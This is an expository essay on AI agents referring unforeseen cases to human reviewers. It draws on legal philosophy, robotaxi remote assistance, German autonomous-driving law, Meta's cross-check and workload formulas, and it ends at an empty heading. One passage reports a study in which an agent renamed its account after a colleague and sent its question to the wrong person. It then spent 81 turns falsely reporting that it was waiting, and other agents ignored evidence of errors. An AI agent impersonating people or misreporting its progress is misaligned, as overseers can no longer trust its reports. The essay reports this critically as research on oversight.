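# Referring cases the rules did not foresee to human decision-makers, and how far this scales

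## Why written norms leave cases for people to decide

AI agents are programs that carry out tasks on someone's behalf, such as placing orders, answering customers, changing software or driving cars. The people who deploy them usually give them written norms, which are rules stating what an agent must, may or must not do. An agent's norm base is the full set of explicit norms that its operators give it. Eventually the agent meets an unanticipated case, a situation for which the norm base gives no answer, conflicting answers, or an answer its authors would reject. The agent then usually makes a referral, which means it hands the case to a human to decide. (Companies often call this escalation.) The human who decides the case is the reviewer, and the decision is the ruling. Driverless-taxi companies and social media platforms already depend on referrals every day. It is much less clear how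 many agents a given number of reviewers can serve this way, and how well.

Suppose a company runs 1,000 purchasing agents under a written purchasing code. The code requires them to collect three quotes for anything above $5,000, take the cheapest one that meets the specification, and pay within 30 days of delivery. A packaging supplier then offers one of the agents a year's worth of cardboard boxes in exchange for old shelving from the company's warehouse. The code has no norm about barter, because its writers assumed, probably without noticing, that purchases cost money. The offer has no price to compare with other quotes, and the agent cannot tell whether it may give away the company's shelving, because nobody expected a purchasing agent to give anything away. So it sends the offer to a purchasing manager and waits.

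### Open texture

Legal philosophers were arguing about cases like this long before AI agents existed. In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, H. L. A. Hart (1958) gave the standard example of a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it is less clear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates, toy cars and aeroplanes. Hart argued that people could not use a general word such as "vehicle" to communicate unless it had some standard instances that nobody doubts. Around this "core of settled meaning" lies a "penumbra of debatable cases", which share some features with the standard instances and lack others. Nature and human invention keep producing new ones. Nothing about a pair of roller skates settles whether they count as a vehicle, and logic does not settle it either, because deduction can start only once somebody has decided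 that the word applies. Hart therefore concluded that "someone must take the responsibility of deciding".

Hart later called this feature of rules their open texture. Writing further rules for interpreting the first ones reduces the doubts but does not remove them, because rules of interpretation use general words too, as Hart observed in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of his 1961 book *The Concept of Law*.

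The term "open texture" came from another philosopher, Friedrich Waismann, who used it for the way words can turn out vague in extreme, hypothetical circumstances. Bix (1991) argues in *H. L. A. Hart and the "Open Texture" of Language* that Hart meant something different, and that readers have misunderstood him by overlooking this. On Bix's reading, Hart mainly argued, as a matter of policy, that people should apply rules in a way that leaves room for discretion, whatever the nature of language may be. That reading suits the purchasing code rather well. The company could add a norm requiring agents to turn down any deal the code does not list. The code would then settle the barter offer, but the agent would refuse it without anyone finding out whether it was a bargain. The company can choose instead to leave such cases to a person, which takes managers' time.

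### Silence, conflict and absurd results

The barter offer is a case of silence, in which no norm applies. The line is a little blurry, because someone could call barter a kind of "purchase" and try to apply the three-quote norm to a deal without a price. In cases of silence, an existing norm often contains a word like this that might or might not cover the case.

In other cases, two norms conflict. Suppose the code requires agents to take the cheapest qualifying quote, and also to place the next order for any critical part with a second supplier if the company has only one for that part. If the existing supplier's quote is the cheapest, the agent cannot obey both norms.

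A norm can also clearly apply and still give an absurd result. If a pipe bursts in the warehouse and the repair will cost $8,000, an agent following a rule that requires three quotes will collect them while the water rises. Lon Fuller's *Positivism and Fidelity to Law* (1958) uses cases of this kind to reply to Hart. In one, local patriots want to mount a working truck from the Second World War on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, but it is far from obvious that a rule against vehicles should exclude a monument. In another, sleeping in a railway station carries a five-dollar fine. The police arrest a passenger who has fallen asleep sitting upright while waiting at 3 a.m. for a delayed train, and a man who has settled down for the night with a blanket and pillow but is not yet asleep. Under the rule's wording, only the passenger is guilty. Fuller thought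 that people find a rule easy to apply when they can see its purpose, and that the ordinary meaning of its words matters much less than Hart supposed.

A bit of logic makes the difference between these cases sharper. The computer scientist Thomas Gordon (1990), in *An Abductive Theory of Legal Issues*, reconstructed the simplest version of Hart's position. Let T be the set of valid rules, F the facts of the case, and q the proposition in question, such as "the agent may accept this offer". The case is clear when

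T ∪ F ⊨ q  or  T ∪ F ⊨ ¬q

where ⊨ means "logically entails" and ¬ means "not". Any other case is hard and calls for discretion. The barter offer is hard by this test, since the code and the facts entail neither answer. Conflicting norms break the test, because they entail both answers at once, and in classical logic contradictory premises entail everything else as well. The simple version avoids this by assuming that the valid rules are consistent. Gordon dropped that assumption and worked with a set of competing interpretations, counting a case as clear only if all the known ones lead to the same result.

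The burst pipe case is clear by the simple test, and by Gordon's too unless somebody has already proposed reading an emergency exception into the code. The rules and the facts entail one answer, but it is a bad one. An agent can in principle find cases where its norms are silent or conflict by examining its norm base. To notice that the answer in the burst pipe case is wrong, it has to know the purpose of the three-quote norm, which the norm's authors may never have written down.

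### Two early programs

Computer scientists met these problems when they tried to turn law into software, work that was under way by the mid-1970s. *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri and colleagues, 1986) describes one of the best-known attempts. The team, working at Imperial College London, translated about 50 of the 73 pages of the British Nationality Act 1981 into rules of the form "A if B and C" for the programming language Prolog. Fariba Sadri, then a student, did the translation in two months without expert legal help. The team estimated that the complete Act came to about 500 rules, of which about 150 ran on a microcomputer with 128 kilobytes of memory.

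The program works backwards from a question. To establish that Peter is a British citizen, it looks for a rule with that conclusion and finds that Peter qualifies if he was born in the United Kingdom after the Act took effect, to a parent who was a citizen or had settled there. It then treats each condition as a new question, until it reaches conditions that no rule defines. It looks up or computes some of these, and prompts the user for facts it cannot have, such as Peter's date of birth. For points that depend on earlier immigration law, Sergot and colleagues allowed for the question to go to a human expert or to a second program that encoded the earlier law.

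The program handled vague terms differently. The Act uses phrases such as "good character" and "reasonable excuse" without defining them. The program assumed that a vague condition held and attached it to the answer, rather than asking the user about it, so it would conclude that Peter is a citizen if he is of good character. A person still had to decide whether he was. Ministerial discretion worked in a similar way. One clause allows the Secretary of State, "in the special circumstances of a particular case", to treat a period of twelve months as six years. Sergot and colleagues wrote a separate rule for this, which applies only if the Secretary of State decides to use it. The program marked where a human decision was needed but did nothing to obtain one.

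The clause on foundlings caused more difficulty. When someone finds a newborn abandoned in the United Kingdom, the Act treats the child as born there to a qualifying parent "unless the contrary is shown". When Prolog evaluates "not", it treats any statement it fails to prove as false. If it did this throughout the clause, the program would fail to prove that the unknown parents qualify, conclude that they do not, and deny the child citizenship, which is the opposite of what the drafters intended. Sergot and colleagues found no good general solution, so they worked around the problem by leaving part of the question to the user. The program asks about the parents' status only after someone has identified both of them.

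Sergot and colleagues also found a gap in the law itself. Suppose a foundling is a citizen because nobody knows who the parents are, and the parents later turn up, neither of them a citizen or settled in the country when the child was born. By the logic of the clause, the conclusion that the child is a citizen no longer holds, and the authorities would have to withdraw it. Sergot and colleagues thought the drafters had not anticipated this. The Act had no provision for it, so anyone deciding such a child's case would have had no help from the text.

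In *The Design of a Legal Analysis Program*, Anne Gardner (1983) required the program to tell questions it had enough information to resolve from questions that competent lawyers could argue either way. Her Stanford dissertation, *Artificial intelligence approach to legal reasoning*, presents this as the most important requirement for a program that reasons about legal problems. It also proposes some first heuristics for telling hard cases from clear ones, a distinction that legal writers had more often taken for granted than explored.

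The program analysed problems about offer and acceptance in contract law, like those in law school exams. Greenspun's *Computer-Aided Law?* retells the main example from Gardner's 1987 book. On 1 July a buyer telegraphs a seller that it has customers for salt and needs a carload immediately, and asks whether the seller will supply one at $2.40 per hundredweight. On 12 July the seller wires back to "accept", adding that the terms are cash on delivery. The next day the buyer posts a purchase order whose small print allows 30 days to pay. Later that day another party offers the buyer salt at $2.30, and the buyer wires the seller to ignore the order. The wire arrives at once and the purchase order a day later. The problem is to determine whether there is a contract.

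Gardner's program goes through the events in order and tracks the legal position in a network of four states, such as "offer pending". The first telegram may have been an offer, or it may have failed as one because its terms were not certain enough or the buyer did not appear ready to be bound. The program keeps both possibilities, and by the end of the events it has nine versions of the parties' legal position. It settles easy questions by deduction. Gordon explains that a question counts as hard when it involves a term that competing rules define. The output is a tree of possibilities that branches at the hard questions, which Gardner expected a judge or jury to answer.

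For the first telegram alone, the program found eight paths and merged them into two. Greenspun notes that a computer could have handled a much larger tree. But a person had to read the tree, and one with thousands of endings, most of them silly, would have been of little use.

It was easy to involve a human with both programs because neither acted on its conclusions, and the user who had asked the question was there to receive the answer. No one is present when the purchasing agent receives the barter offer, so it has to find someone while the supplier waits.

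### The case for asking a person

A manager who receives the offer can ask what the three-quote norm is for. Presumably it exists to keep the company from overpaying and its buyers from favouring their friends. The manager can check the deal against both aims, perhaps by having someone value the shelving. Fuller wanted judges to use this kind of judgment in every case. Hart thought it unavoidable in the penumbra, where a decision can be rational without following from the rules, and where its soundness seems to depend on some idea of what the law ought to be.

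Hart makes a good argument that somebody must use judgment when the rules do not settle a case, but it does not quite show that the judgment has to be human. A capable AI model can also work out what a purchasing norm is for, and people do not always make that effort. The "formalist" judge in Hart's essay, for example, interprets a general term without considering social values or consequences.

Authority is a stronger reason to leave some cases to people. The Nationality Act gives the Secretary of State a certain discretion, and a program that correctly predicted every decision the minister made would still not have exercised it. Similarly, the manager's approval of the barter deal commits the company because the company has given the manager that power. The company could give its agents the same power, but many companies would hesitate, partly because of accountability. If the shelving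 turns out to be worth ten times as much as the boxes, the company can ask the manager to explain and can withdraw the power to approve such deals. If an agent had approved the deal, the company could rewrite its instructions or switch it off, but the blame would pass to whoever deployed it.

None of this helps much unless a competent and informed person is available in time. The manager has to know enough about the business to judge a barter, and has to learn what the agent knows, such as that this supplier missed two deliveries last year. The manager also has to be at work and have time for the question before the supplier takes the boxes elsewhere. Courts meet most of these conditions through procedure, because the case waits for the judge and lawyers for both sides present the facts and arguments. A company has to meet them through staffing. One odd offer might take the manager ten minutes,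 but 999 other agents are working under the same code and may refer questions too.

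## How a referral works, from the agent's question to the ruling

Before the barter offer reaches the purchasing manager, the agent notices that its norms do not settle the matter, decides whether to wait, writes up the case and picks someone to send it to. After the manager rules, the agent must act on the ruling and record it. Robotaxi companies, social media platforms and makers of software agents all use some version of this sequence, but their versions differ considerably, partly because waiting has different consequences for each.

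### The steps, and the choices at each one

An agent can notice a problem by itself, as the purchasing agent does when it looks for a price to compare and finds none. The company can also write triggers into the software around the agent that send a manager any order above $20,000 or any deal that gives away company property. These triggers work even when the agent is confident and wrong, but somebody has to write them in advance, and people who did not think of barter will not write a trigger for it. A broad trigger, such as "anything other than a cash purchase", would have caught the offer, but it would also have sent the manager many harmless refunds and free samples.

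The agent then either waits for a ruling before it acts (a blocking referral) or continues with a provisional answer and adjusts when the ruling arrives. A robotaxi that stops to ask may be standing in a traffic lane, so designers have to decide what an agent does while it waits and what happens if nobody replies. The purchasing agent could send the supplier a holding message and turn the offer down if it has heard nothing by Friday. Aurora (2026), which operates driverless trucks, told the US senator Edward Markey that a truck whose request goes unanswered makes a safe manoeuvre by itself, such as pulling off the freeway.

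The next step is the handoff, in which the agent transfers the case and its information to the reviewer. The agent can ask a closed question, such as "May I exchange 40 shelving units for a year's supply of boxes?" A manager can answer that quickly, and the agent already knows how to carry out either answer. But the agent has chosen the options, and a manager who would rather sell the shelving for cash may not think of it. An open question, such as "A supplier has offered this. What should I do?", doesn't limit the manager to those options, but it takes longer to answer, and the agent may misunderstand the reply or be unable to carry it out. Some systems compromise by having the agent propose a plan, which the reviewer can approve or replace.

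The case also has to go to a particular person. A generalist, such as the buyer on duty, is easier to find than a specialist, but the facilities manager knows whether the warehouse still needs the shelving, and an accountant knows how the tax office treats barter. Reviewers also differ in authority. The buyer on duty may understand the deal but have no power to give away company property, and would then have to pass the case up, which adds another handoff.

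The ruling can be advice or a binding order. Advice makes sense when the agent has better information than the reviewer at the moment of acting. For example, a car can detect a cyclist who was not there when the reviewer looked at the camera images, and it should avoid the cyclist even though the reviewer approved the route. The purchasing manager's ruling is binding because it commits the company, and an agent that treated it as one opinion among several would defeat the purpose of asking. The agent should still check that the facts hold before acting, since the supplier may have withdrawn the offer.

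The record can be as brief as "approved, 14:32", or it can include what the reviewer saw, what they decided and why. The brief version is enough to establish who gave permission, but anyone who wants to apply the ruling to the next barter offer will need the reasons.

### Robotaxis: Waymo and Tesla

Robotaxi companies handle referrals through remote assistance, which is advice that a person elsewhere gives to a driverless vehicle without driving it. In February 2026 Markey asked seven American companies to describe their arrangements, and the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey published the replies on 31 March. Its accompanying report, *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), found that the staff generally offer guidance, approve plans or clear up confusion, and leave the steering, braking and acceleration to the vehicle. Tesla is the main exception. (The companies call these people agents, operators,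 specialists or "tacticians". They are all reviewers in the sense used here.)

Waymo's reviewers answer requests from the cars' driving software rather than watching particular cars, according to the company's *Advice, not control* (2026). Waymo's letter to Markey describes the sequence. The software sends a request when it meets an ambiguous situation in which more context might help, even if it could confidently proceed without it. A matching system then finds a free reviewer certified for that type of request. The reviewer looks at the situation, enters a response, and returns to a common pool to wait for a request from another car.

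The car keeps making its own driving decisions while it waits, and in the great majority of cases the software resolves the question before the reviewer answers. The request is therefore closer to asking for a second opinion than for permission. The exchange takes seconds on average. Most of that must be the reviewer's time, because Waymo gives a median one-way signal delay of only about 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 milliseconds for those in the Philippines.

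A reviewer may only have to check whether someone is still in the car or whether the seats are clean, or may have to suggest a path around an obstacle. In one example from Waymo's letter, a car delayed taking a suggested route because it had detected a cyclist about to cross it. Once the road was clear, the car backed up to make space, the reviewer proposed rejoining the road, and the car did so. The software can also reject a suggestion outright. Waymo says it checks with every software release that the software's ability to delay or reject suggestions works as designed, but federal investigators found that one of its cars passed a stopped school bus after relying on wrong information from a reviewer.

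Waymo's Event Response Team handles harder cases. It is based entirely in the United States and consists of the company's most experienced reviewers. They deal with collisions, talk to the police and the passengers, collect data for regulators and arrange towing. The car's software is designed to pull over after a collision whether or not anyone has confirmed the crash. If a car has stopped in the lane next to the shoulder of a fast road, a team member can prompt it to move forward at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles, until it is out of the lane. As of February 2026, nobody had used this tool outside training.

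Other companies rely more on approval. Motional told the senator that its car comes to a safe stop when it meets something like unusual traffic controls at a pickup point, then sends the reviewer some context and a proposed plan. The reviewer can approve the plan or suggest a different one, such as two lane changes in a row to get around the blockage. This is a blocking, partly closed referral. If nobody can solve the problem remotely, the car stays where it is and Motional may send someone. May Mobility also asks its reviewers to approve proposed choices that would take the vehicle outside its pre-approved behaviour, though the reviewers can make their own suggestions.

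Tesla's letter describes wider powers. Either the car or a passenger can ask for help, and passengers can talk to a reviewer over two-way audio. Requests go into a queue and Tesla's software assigns them, so reviewers cannot connect to cars as they please. A reviewer can give advice, change the car's path or destination, lock or unlock the doors, reboot systems, or "nudge" the car a short distance forwards or backwards.

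If none of that works, the reviewer can drive the car. Tesla describes this as a last resort for rare cases, used to move a badly placed car without waiting for a field worker or the emergency services. The reviewer can take control only at 2 mph or less (elsewhere in the letter, Tesla says direct input must begin from a standstill). If the driving software grants direct access, the reviewer can go up to 10 mph. Before accepting commands, the system checks the connection quality and the vehicle's condition.

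Waymo says it avoids remote driving altogether because of delay. A suggested route can arrive slightly late, because the car checks it against current conditions before using it, but a person who is steering has to react to an old picture. Tesla's speed limit makes this less serious. With a round-trip delay of 300 milliseconds, a car travels about 1.3 metres at 10 mph before even an instant reaction could take effect, compared with 8 metres at 60 mph. But low speed does not improve the reviewer's judgment, and direct driving gives the car's software less chance to correct it.

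All of these companies keep records. Waymo says it logs every interaction and audits the logs regularly. Tesla logs all remote actions and audits a selection of sessions each week. May Mobility adds the reviewers' proposals to the vehicle's log and records the reviewers' screens.

### The German technical supervisor

The American companies largely designed these arrangements themselves. Germany wrote one into law in 2021, when it added provisions on autonomous driving to its Road Traffic Act, the *Straßenverkehrsgesetz (StVG)*. The provisions cover vehicles that drive themselves within an approved area. The explanatory memorandum gives shuttle buses and goods transport as examples (Library of Congress, 2021). Each vehicle must have a "technical supervisor", whom section 1d defines as a natural person who can deactivate the vehicle and approve driving manoeuvres for it. This rules out a company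 or a computer program. The supervisor does not have to watch the journey continuously and does not steer remotely, according to the German federal government's *Bringing autonomous driving into the realm of practice*.

Suppose a broken-down lorry blocks the lane, and the only way past is across a solid line that vehicles must not cross. A human driver might look carefully and go round. Under section 1e of the statute, a vehicle that could continue only by breaking traffic law must put itself into a "minimal-risk state", which means stopping in the safest place it can and switching on its hazard lights. It must then propose possible manoeuvres to the supervisor, with enough data to judge them.

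Under Section 1f, the supervisor must assess the manoeuvre and approve it if the data make an assessment possible and the manoeuvre would not endanger road safety. The supervisor does not have to consider whether the manoeuvre complies with traffic law, which makes sense because the vehicle would not have stopped if it had a lawful way to continue. This resembles the problem of Fuller's truck on its pedestal, and here the law gives the supervisor the power to make the exception.

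When the vehicle cannot handle a situation for some other reason, the statute also accepts a system that prompts the supervisor, with time to spare, to specify a manoeuvre, which the vehicle then carries out by itself. The question is more open than in the first route because the supervisor has to come up with the answer. The vehicle must check the specified manoeuvre, and if it would endanger road users or bystanders, the vehicle must refuse and go into the minimal-risk state instead. This right of refusal is narrower than Waymo's, since the provision mentions only danger to people, while Waymo's software can reject advice whenever it judges this appropriate.

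The supervisor also must contact the passengers immediately whenever the vehicle enters the minimal-risk state. Section 1g requires the vehicle's keeper to store the number and times of approved manoeuvres, along with any commands sent to the vehicle from outside. The federal motor transport authority can collect these data, together with the supervisor's name and proof of qualifications, so it can trace an approval to a person.

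### Meta's tiers

On Facebook and Instagram, posts usually come under review when Meta's automated systems detect them or users report them. Software or an ordinary human reviewer then applies the standard rules. Meta deliberately leaves ordinary reviewers little room for interpretation. It told the Oversight Board, the outside body that reviews its content decisions, that it prefers these reviewers not to infer what a user intended, because this reduces subjectivity and lets it apply the rules at scale. Reviewers do not have to document their reasons beyond classifying the post.

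Meta lets only its specialised teams, not these reviewers, apply some of its content rules, generally because applying them well takes extra context. These rules are called escalation-only policies, and one example is a ban on violent threats against law enforcement officials. The specialised teams also control two exceptions. The "spirit of the policy" allowance covers posts that break the wording of a rule but not its intent. The newsworthiness allowance covers posts that break a rule but serve the public interest. Meta's *Our approach to newsworthy content* traces that allowance to October 2016, after worldwide criticism of the company for removing the "Napalm Girl" photograph, a famous image from the Vietnam War of a naked child fleeing an attack. A rule against nude pictures of children plainly covered the photograph, but few people thought it should. An ordinary reviewer who came across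 a similar picture today could notice the same problem but could not make the exception.

Meta's cross-check programme, which gives certain posts extra review before Meta acts against them, is an example of tiered review. The Oversight Board's *Policy advisory opinion on Meta's cross-check program* describes it as it operated in 2022. A post entered the programme after an initial finding that it broke the rules. Posts by users on special lists, such as politicians, media organisations and business partners, went in automatically. An algorithm, rather than a reviewer who was unsure, selected others based on factors including the sensitivity of the topic, the expected audience, the severity of the penalty and the chance that the initial finding was mistaken.

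A listed user's post went first to a Regional Market Team, which knew the local language and context. If that team found no violation, the case ended there. Otherwise it went to the Early Response Team, which, unlike the Market Team, could apply the escalation-only policies and both allowances. The Early Response Team knew the policies better but lacked regional and language expertise, so it relied on the Market Team for translations and background.

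At higher levels, people used their own judgment about when to refer a case. The Early Response Team could consult subject experts and the legal, communications and public policy teams if a case tested the limits of how a rule could be interpreted, carried a significant risk, or caused disagreement inside the company. The case could then go to senior leadership. Rarely, the team sent an urgent or especially risky case there directly.

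A listed user's post stayed online throughout the referral, sometimes for days. Reviewers at any level could clear the post, but only the Early Response Team or someone above it could authorise action against it. For a post that the algorithm had selected, the Market Team usually made the final decision. If nobody reviewed such a post in time, Meta applied the original decision.

The Oversight Board sits above all of this. Its *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions* page describes standard decisions, which involve an in-depth review, expedited decisions for urgent cases, and summary decisions for cases in which Meta has already changed its mind. Meta must carry out all of them. The Board essentially has two options, to uphold or to overturn what Meta did with a post.

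The Board also gives advice in response to open questions. The cross-check opinion began as a request from Meta, which asked, among other things, what criteria it should use to decide who gets on the lists. The Board put 74 questions to the company, received 87 public comments and held four regional workshops before making 32 recommendations. Recommendations do not bind Meta, so the Board can issue a binding order about a removed photograph but can only suggest changes to the rule that led to its removal. Meta publishes a response to each recommendation, and its *Oversight Board recommendations* page gives some of them statuses such as "Implementing in Part" or "Assessing Feasibility".

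### Permission prompts in software agents

A software agent's reviewer is often its user. In *Agent-Native Applications*, Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026) use "human-in-the-loop checkpoint" for a point where a running program pauses to get permission, clarification or other input from a person.

Suppose a coding agent is tidying up a company's customer database and decides to delete an old table. The agent asks to run the delete command, and the program around it intercepts the request. In a common design, that program lists some actions the agent may take freely, such as reading files, and others it may never take. For any other action, the program displays a permission prompt that shows the user the proposed action, and waits for a reply. The user can usually allow the action once, allow similar actions from then on, or refuse and explain what to do instead. The program then runs or blocks the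 command and passes the result back to the agent, which continues from there.

A permission prompt, a trigger of the kind described earlier, depends on the type of action and not on the agent's doubts, so the agent has to ask before deleting something even when it is quite sure. An unforeseen case causes no prompt if every action involved is on the permitted list. For example, an agent that may edit customer records can merge the records of two customers who share a name without anyone hearing about it.

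A clarifying question relies on the agent to notice the problem. The agent might see that the old table contains customers who have closed their accounts, and ask whether to move them to the new table or archive them. It can offer a choice of answers or leave the question open. The person who assigned the task is often the best one to ask, because they know what it was for. But they may be a poor judge of a delete command, so a company could put a database administrator at that checkpoint instead.

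The two also differ in how firmly the answer binds the agent. If a user refuses permission, the surrounding program will not run the command, whether or not the agent cooperates. The answer to a clarifying question is more text for the agent to consider, and the agent may misread it. For this reason, Luo and Leon-Garcia want the limits on an application enforced from outside, without relying on any agent's self-restraint. In their design, the developers write down in advance which agents, tools, data sources and checkpoints make up an application and what each may do. A separate layer of software then checks the interactions these limits govern and produces a record for later audit.

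A checkpoint blocks the work that depends on it. In an application with several agents, the others may be able to carry on, but the deletion has to wait until the user returns.

| Design choice | Robotaxis | Meta (cross-check as of 2022) | Software agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| What starts a referral | The car's software detects an ambiguous situation. In Germany, the lack of any lawful way to continue also starts one. | A list of users or a ranking algorithm. Higher up, the reviewers' own judgment. | The type of action for a permission prompt, the agent's own doubt for a clarifying question. |
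| Blocking or not | Waymo's car keeps driving where it can. Motional's car stops first, and so must a German vehicle with no lawful way on. | The post stays up, and its removal waits. | Blocking for the action or task in question. |
| Closed or open question | Mostly closed or a proposed plan, with some open requests for a path. | Closed for individual posts. Meta can put open questions to the Oversight Board. | Closed for permission, closed or open for clarification. |
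| Advice or binding order | Advice at Waymo. Tesla's staff can also drive the car, at up to 10 mph. A German vehicle must refuse a dangerous manoeuvre. | Binding, including the Board's case decisions. The Board's recommendations are advice. | The surrounding program enforces a refusal of permission. The agent has to interpret an answer to its question. |
| Generalist or specialist | A common pool at Waymo, with specialists for collisions and other complex events. | Regional generalists first, then policy specialists, then senior leadership. | Usually the user, though a company can assign a specialist. |
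| If nobody answers | The vehicle continues if it safely can, or stops somewhere safe. | A listed user's post stays up. For other posts, the original decision eventually takes effect. | The action does not go ahead. |

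## How many referrals a growing population of agents produces

The number of questions that reach the purchasing manager depends on how many agents the company runs and how busy they are. It also depends on when the company wants the agents to ask, because answering some questions costs the company more than a mistake would.

### When asking pays

A referral takes up the manager's time and keeps the supplier waiting, so it has to prevent enough mistakes to be worth it. Let p_A be the probability that the agent decides the case wrongly, p_R the same probability for the reviewer, and L the loss from a wrong decision. The agent should refer the case if

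(p_A − p_R) × L > cost of the reviewer's time + cost of the delay

Suppose a wrong decision about the barter offer would cost the company $2,000, and the agent would get it wrong 10% of the time and the manager 4%. Referring the offer cuts the expected loss from $200 to $80, a saving of $120. If ten minutes of the manager's time cost $10 and the delay costs another $10, the agent should refer it.

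At these costs, a referral saves money on average only if the manager's error probability is more than one percentage point below the agent's. If a better model brought the agent's error probability down to 5%, the referral would save $20 and cost $20, and with any further improvement it would cost more than it saved. Referrals also lose money when the stakes are low, so with the original error probabilities, the agent should keep any decision where a mistake would cost less than about $333. The company may still want a manager to approve some of these deals for reasons of authority rather than accuracy.

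*On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), by the engineer C. K. Chow, gives an early version of this rule for machines that recognise patterns such as printed characters. The machine should decline to answer whenever the probability that its best guess is right falls below a threshold, which depends on the cost of declining relative to the cost of a mistake. Chow's rule does not account for the reviewer's own mistakes. With the barter numbers, it would make the agent refer anything it had more than a 1% chance of getting wrong. Because the manager is wrong 4% of the time, the agent should refer only cases it has more than a 5% chance of getting wrong.

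*Predict Responsibly* (2018), by David Madras, Toniann Pitassi and Richard Zemel, introduced "learning to defer", which accounts for the reviewer's mistakes. The model is trained both to make decisions and to select which ones to hand over, given how a particular human decides. It may keep a case even when its prediction is uncertain, because the reviewer would probably do worse.

All of this assumes the company can always buy more of the manager's time at a fixed price. Once the reviewers are fully occupied, each new referral displaces another, and the company should rank cases by how much they save per minute of review. Reviewing the barter offer takes ten minutes and saves $110 after the cost of delay, or $11 a minute. A suspicious invoice that takes one minute to check and saves $30 should go first. If there are enough cases like the invoice to fill the day, the agent should decide the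 barter offer alone, even though it passes the original test. Jean Alves and colleagues studied a similar problem in fraud detection in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024). Their method estimates how likely each analyst is to get each case wrong, then distributes the cases without exceeding anyone's capacity.

### From one referral to a workload

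The total amount of work is a simple product:

reviewers needed = agents × decisions per agent per hour × referral rate × handling time in hours

The referral rate is the share of an agent's decisions that it refers, and the handling time is the reviewer's working time on one referral. If the company's 1,000 agents each make 100 decisions an hour and refer 0.1% of them, the managers receive 100 referrals an hour. At five minutes each, that is 500 minutes of work, enough to occupy 8.3 people full-time for the hour. The company would need more people than that, because people take breaks and referrals arrive at uneven intervals, which would leave some referrals waiting.

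With 10,000 agents, the company would need 83 reviewers unless the referral rate fell to one decision in 10,000. Faster agents also increase the load, since an agent that makes 200 decisions an hour asks as many questions as two agents that make 100 each.

The referral rate may well fall as models improve and managers' rulings get reused, but the average handling time could rise because the easy questions are likely to disappear first. If the rate halved and the average referral took eight minutes instead of five, the company would need 6.7 reviewers, only a fifth fewer than before. Reviewers may also make more mistakes as their load grows, which raises p_R and makes each referral less useful.

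The 0.1% rate also assumes that the agents refer exactly the right cases. Suppose instead that 100 of the 100,000 decisions each hour are unanticipated cases, and that the agents notice 90 of them but also ask unnecessarily about 1% of the ordinary decisions. The 999 unnecessary referrals bring the total to 1,089 an hour, so more than nine in ten are false alarms. At five minutes per referral, the company would need about 91 reviewers, or about 24 if they could dismiss each false alarm in one minute. When unanticipated cases are rare, the workload depends much more on how often agents ask unnecessarily than on how often they meet a case that needs a person.

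Agents can also ask too rarely. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent AI systems. An AI model read each run in full and recorded where the error entered and whether anything contradicted it. In 72% of the runs, evidence against the error was available before the failure, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. Something flagged a problem in only 31% of the runs, and no response removed the error.

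These figures do not measure how often agents notice problems overall, because the sample leaves out every run in which a timely question prevented failure. But they are a reason not to treat a low referral rate as good news. In another run that Wang and colleagues describe, an agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find some software. It renamed its account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. A count of referrals might include that message, although it never reached anyone who could answer it.

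### Cases that arise between agents

The formula so far makes the workload proportional to the number of agents. That is reasonable if each agent works alone, but purchasing agents share suppliers, budgets and warehouse space. Suppose five of them each order $6,000 of packaging from the same supplier on the same day. Each order is within the norms, but the company now has $30,000 of packaging on the way, and the manager who approves single orders above $20,000 has not been told. If one of the agents notices, the purchasing code may have no rule for which orders to cancel.

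N agents form N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so 1,000 agents form 499,500 pairs and 2,000 agents form 1,999,000. Doubling the number of agents roughly quadruples the number of pairs. If every pair has some small chance of producing an unanticipated case, then

referrals per hour = a × N + b × N(N − 1)/2

where a is the hourly number of referrals from each agent's own work and b the number from each pair. Take a = 0.1, as in the example, and suppose that a pair produces one referral every 50,000 hours, so that b = 0.00002. With 1,000 agents, the pairs add 10 referrals an hour to the 100 that the agents produce separately, and the managers might not notice the difference. With 10,000 agents, the pairs produce about 1,000 an hour, as many as the agents' separate work.

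This is closer to a worst case for pairs than to a forecast, because most agents in a large company would never deal with each other. If each agent interacts with about 20 others regardless of the company's size, there are about 10 × N interacting pairs, and the workload is again proportional to N. A company can limit how many others each agent interacts with by dividing suppliers and budgets among small groups of agents. But counting pairs misses problems that appear only in larger groups, like the one in the packaging example, which involved five agents.

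There seems to be no good measurement of b. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, lists many ways in which interactions between agents can go wrong, including "oversight that saturates faster than humans can intervene", but does not estimate how often they happen. It explains that interactions are harder to govern when agents belong to different organisations, because no single organisation controls the whole system. One case could therefore need two rulings. If the purchasing agent and a supplier's sales agent reach a deal that neither company's norms cover, each may have to ask its own manager, and the managers may disagree.

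### How many agents one person can serve

Robotics researchers approached the problem from the reviewer's side, by asking how many robots one person could operate. Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich called this number fan-out in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003). It can be written as

fan-out = (time an agent runs alone + interaction time) / interaction time

A robot that works alone for nine minutes and then needs one minute of attention has a fan-out of 10, because the operator can help nine other robots before the first needs help again. A purchasing agent that makes 100 decisions an hour and refers 0.1% of them works alone for 10 hours, or 600 minutes, between referrals. If each referral takes five minutes, the agent's fan-out is (600 + 5)/5, or 121. The volume formula gives 120 agents per reviewer, one fewer, because the fan-out formula assumes that the agent stops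 while the reviewer works on its case.

Interaction time has to include everything the person does for an agent, such as finding out which one needs help and understanding what it was doing. This matters a lot when the interactions are short. If a ruling takes 20 seconds but the reviewer first needs 40 seconds to understand the situation, the fan-out is about a third of what you would calculate from the ruling time alone.

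Fan-out is also an upper limit, because it assumes that agents take turns asking and that the reviewer never rests. Real agents sometimes ask at the same time, so a company that wants quick answers has to keep some reviewers free and give each person fewer agents than the formula allows. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, contrasts oversight through commands with the allocation of attention, which he considers a basic requirement for systems of agents. Fan-out estimates the maximum number of agents one reviewer's attention can cover.

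### What the robotaxi companies have disclosed

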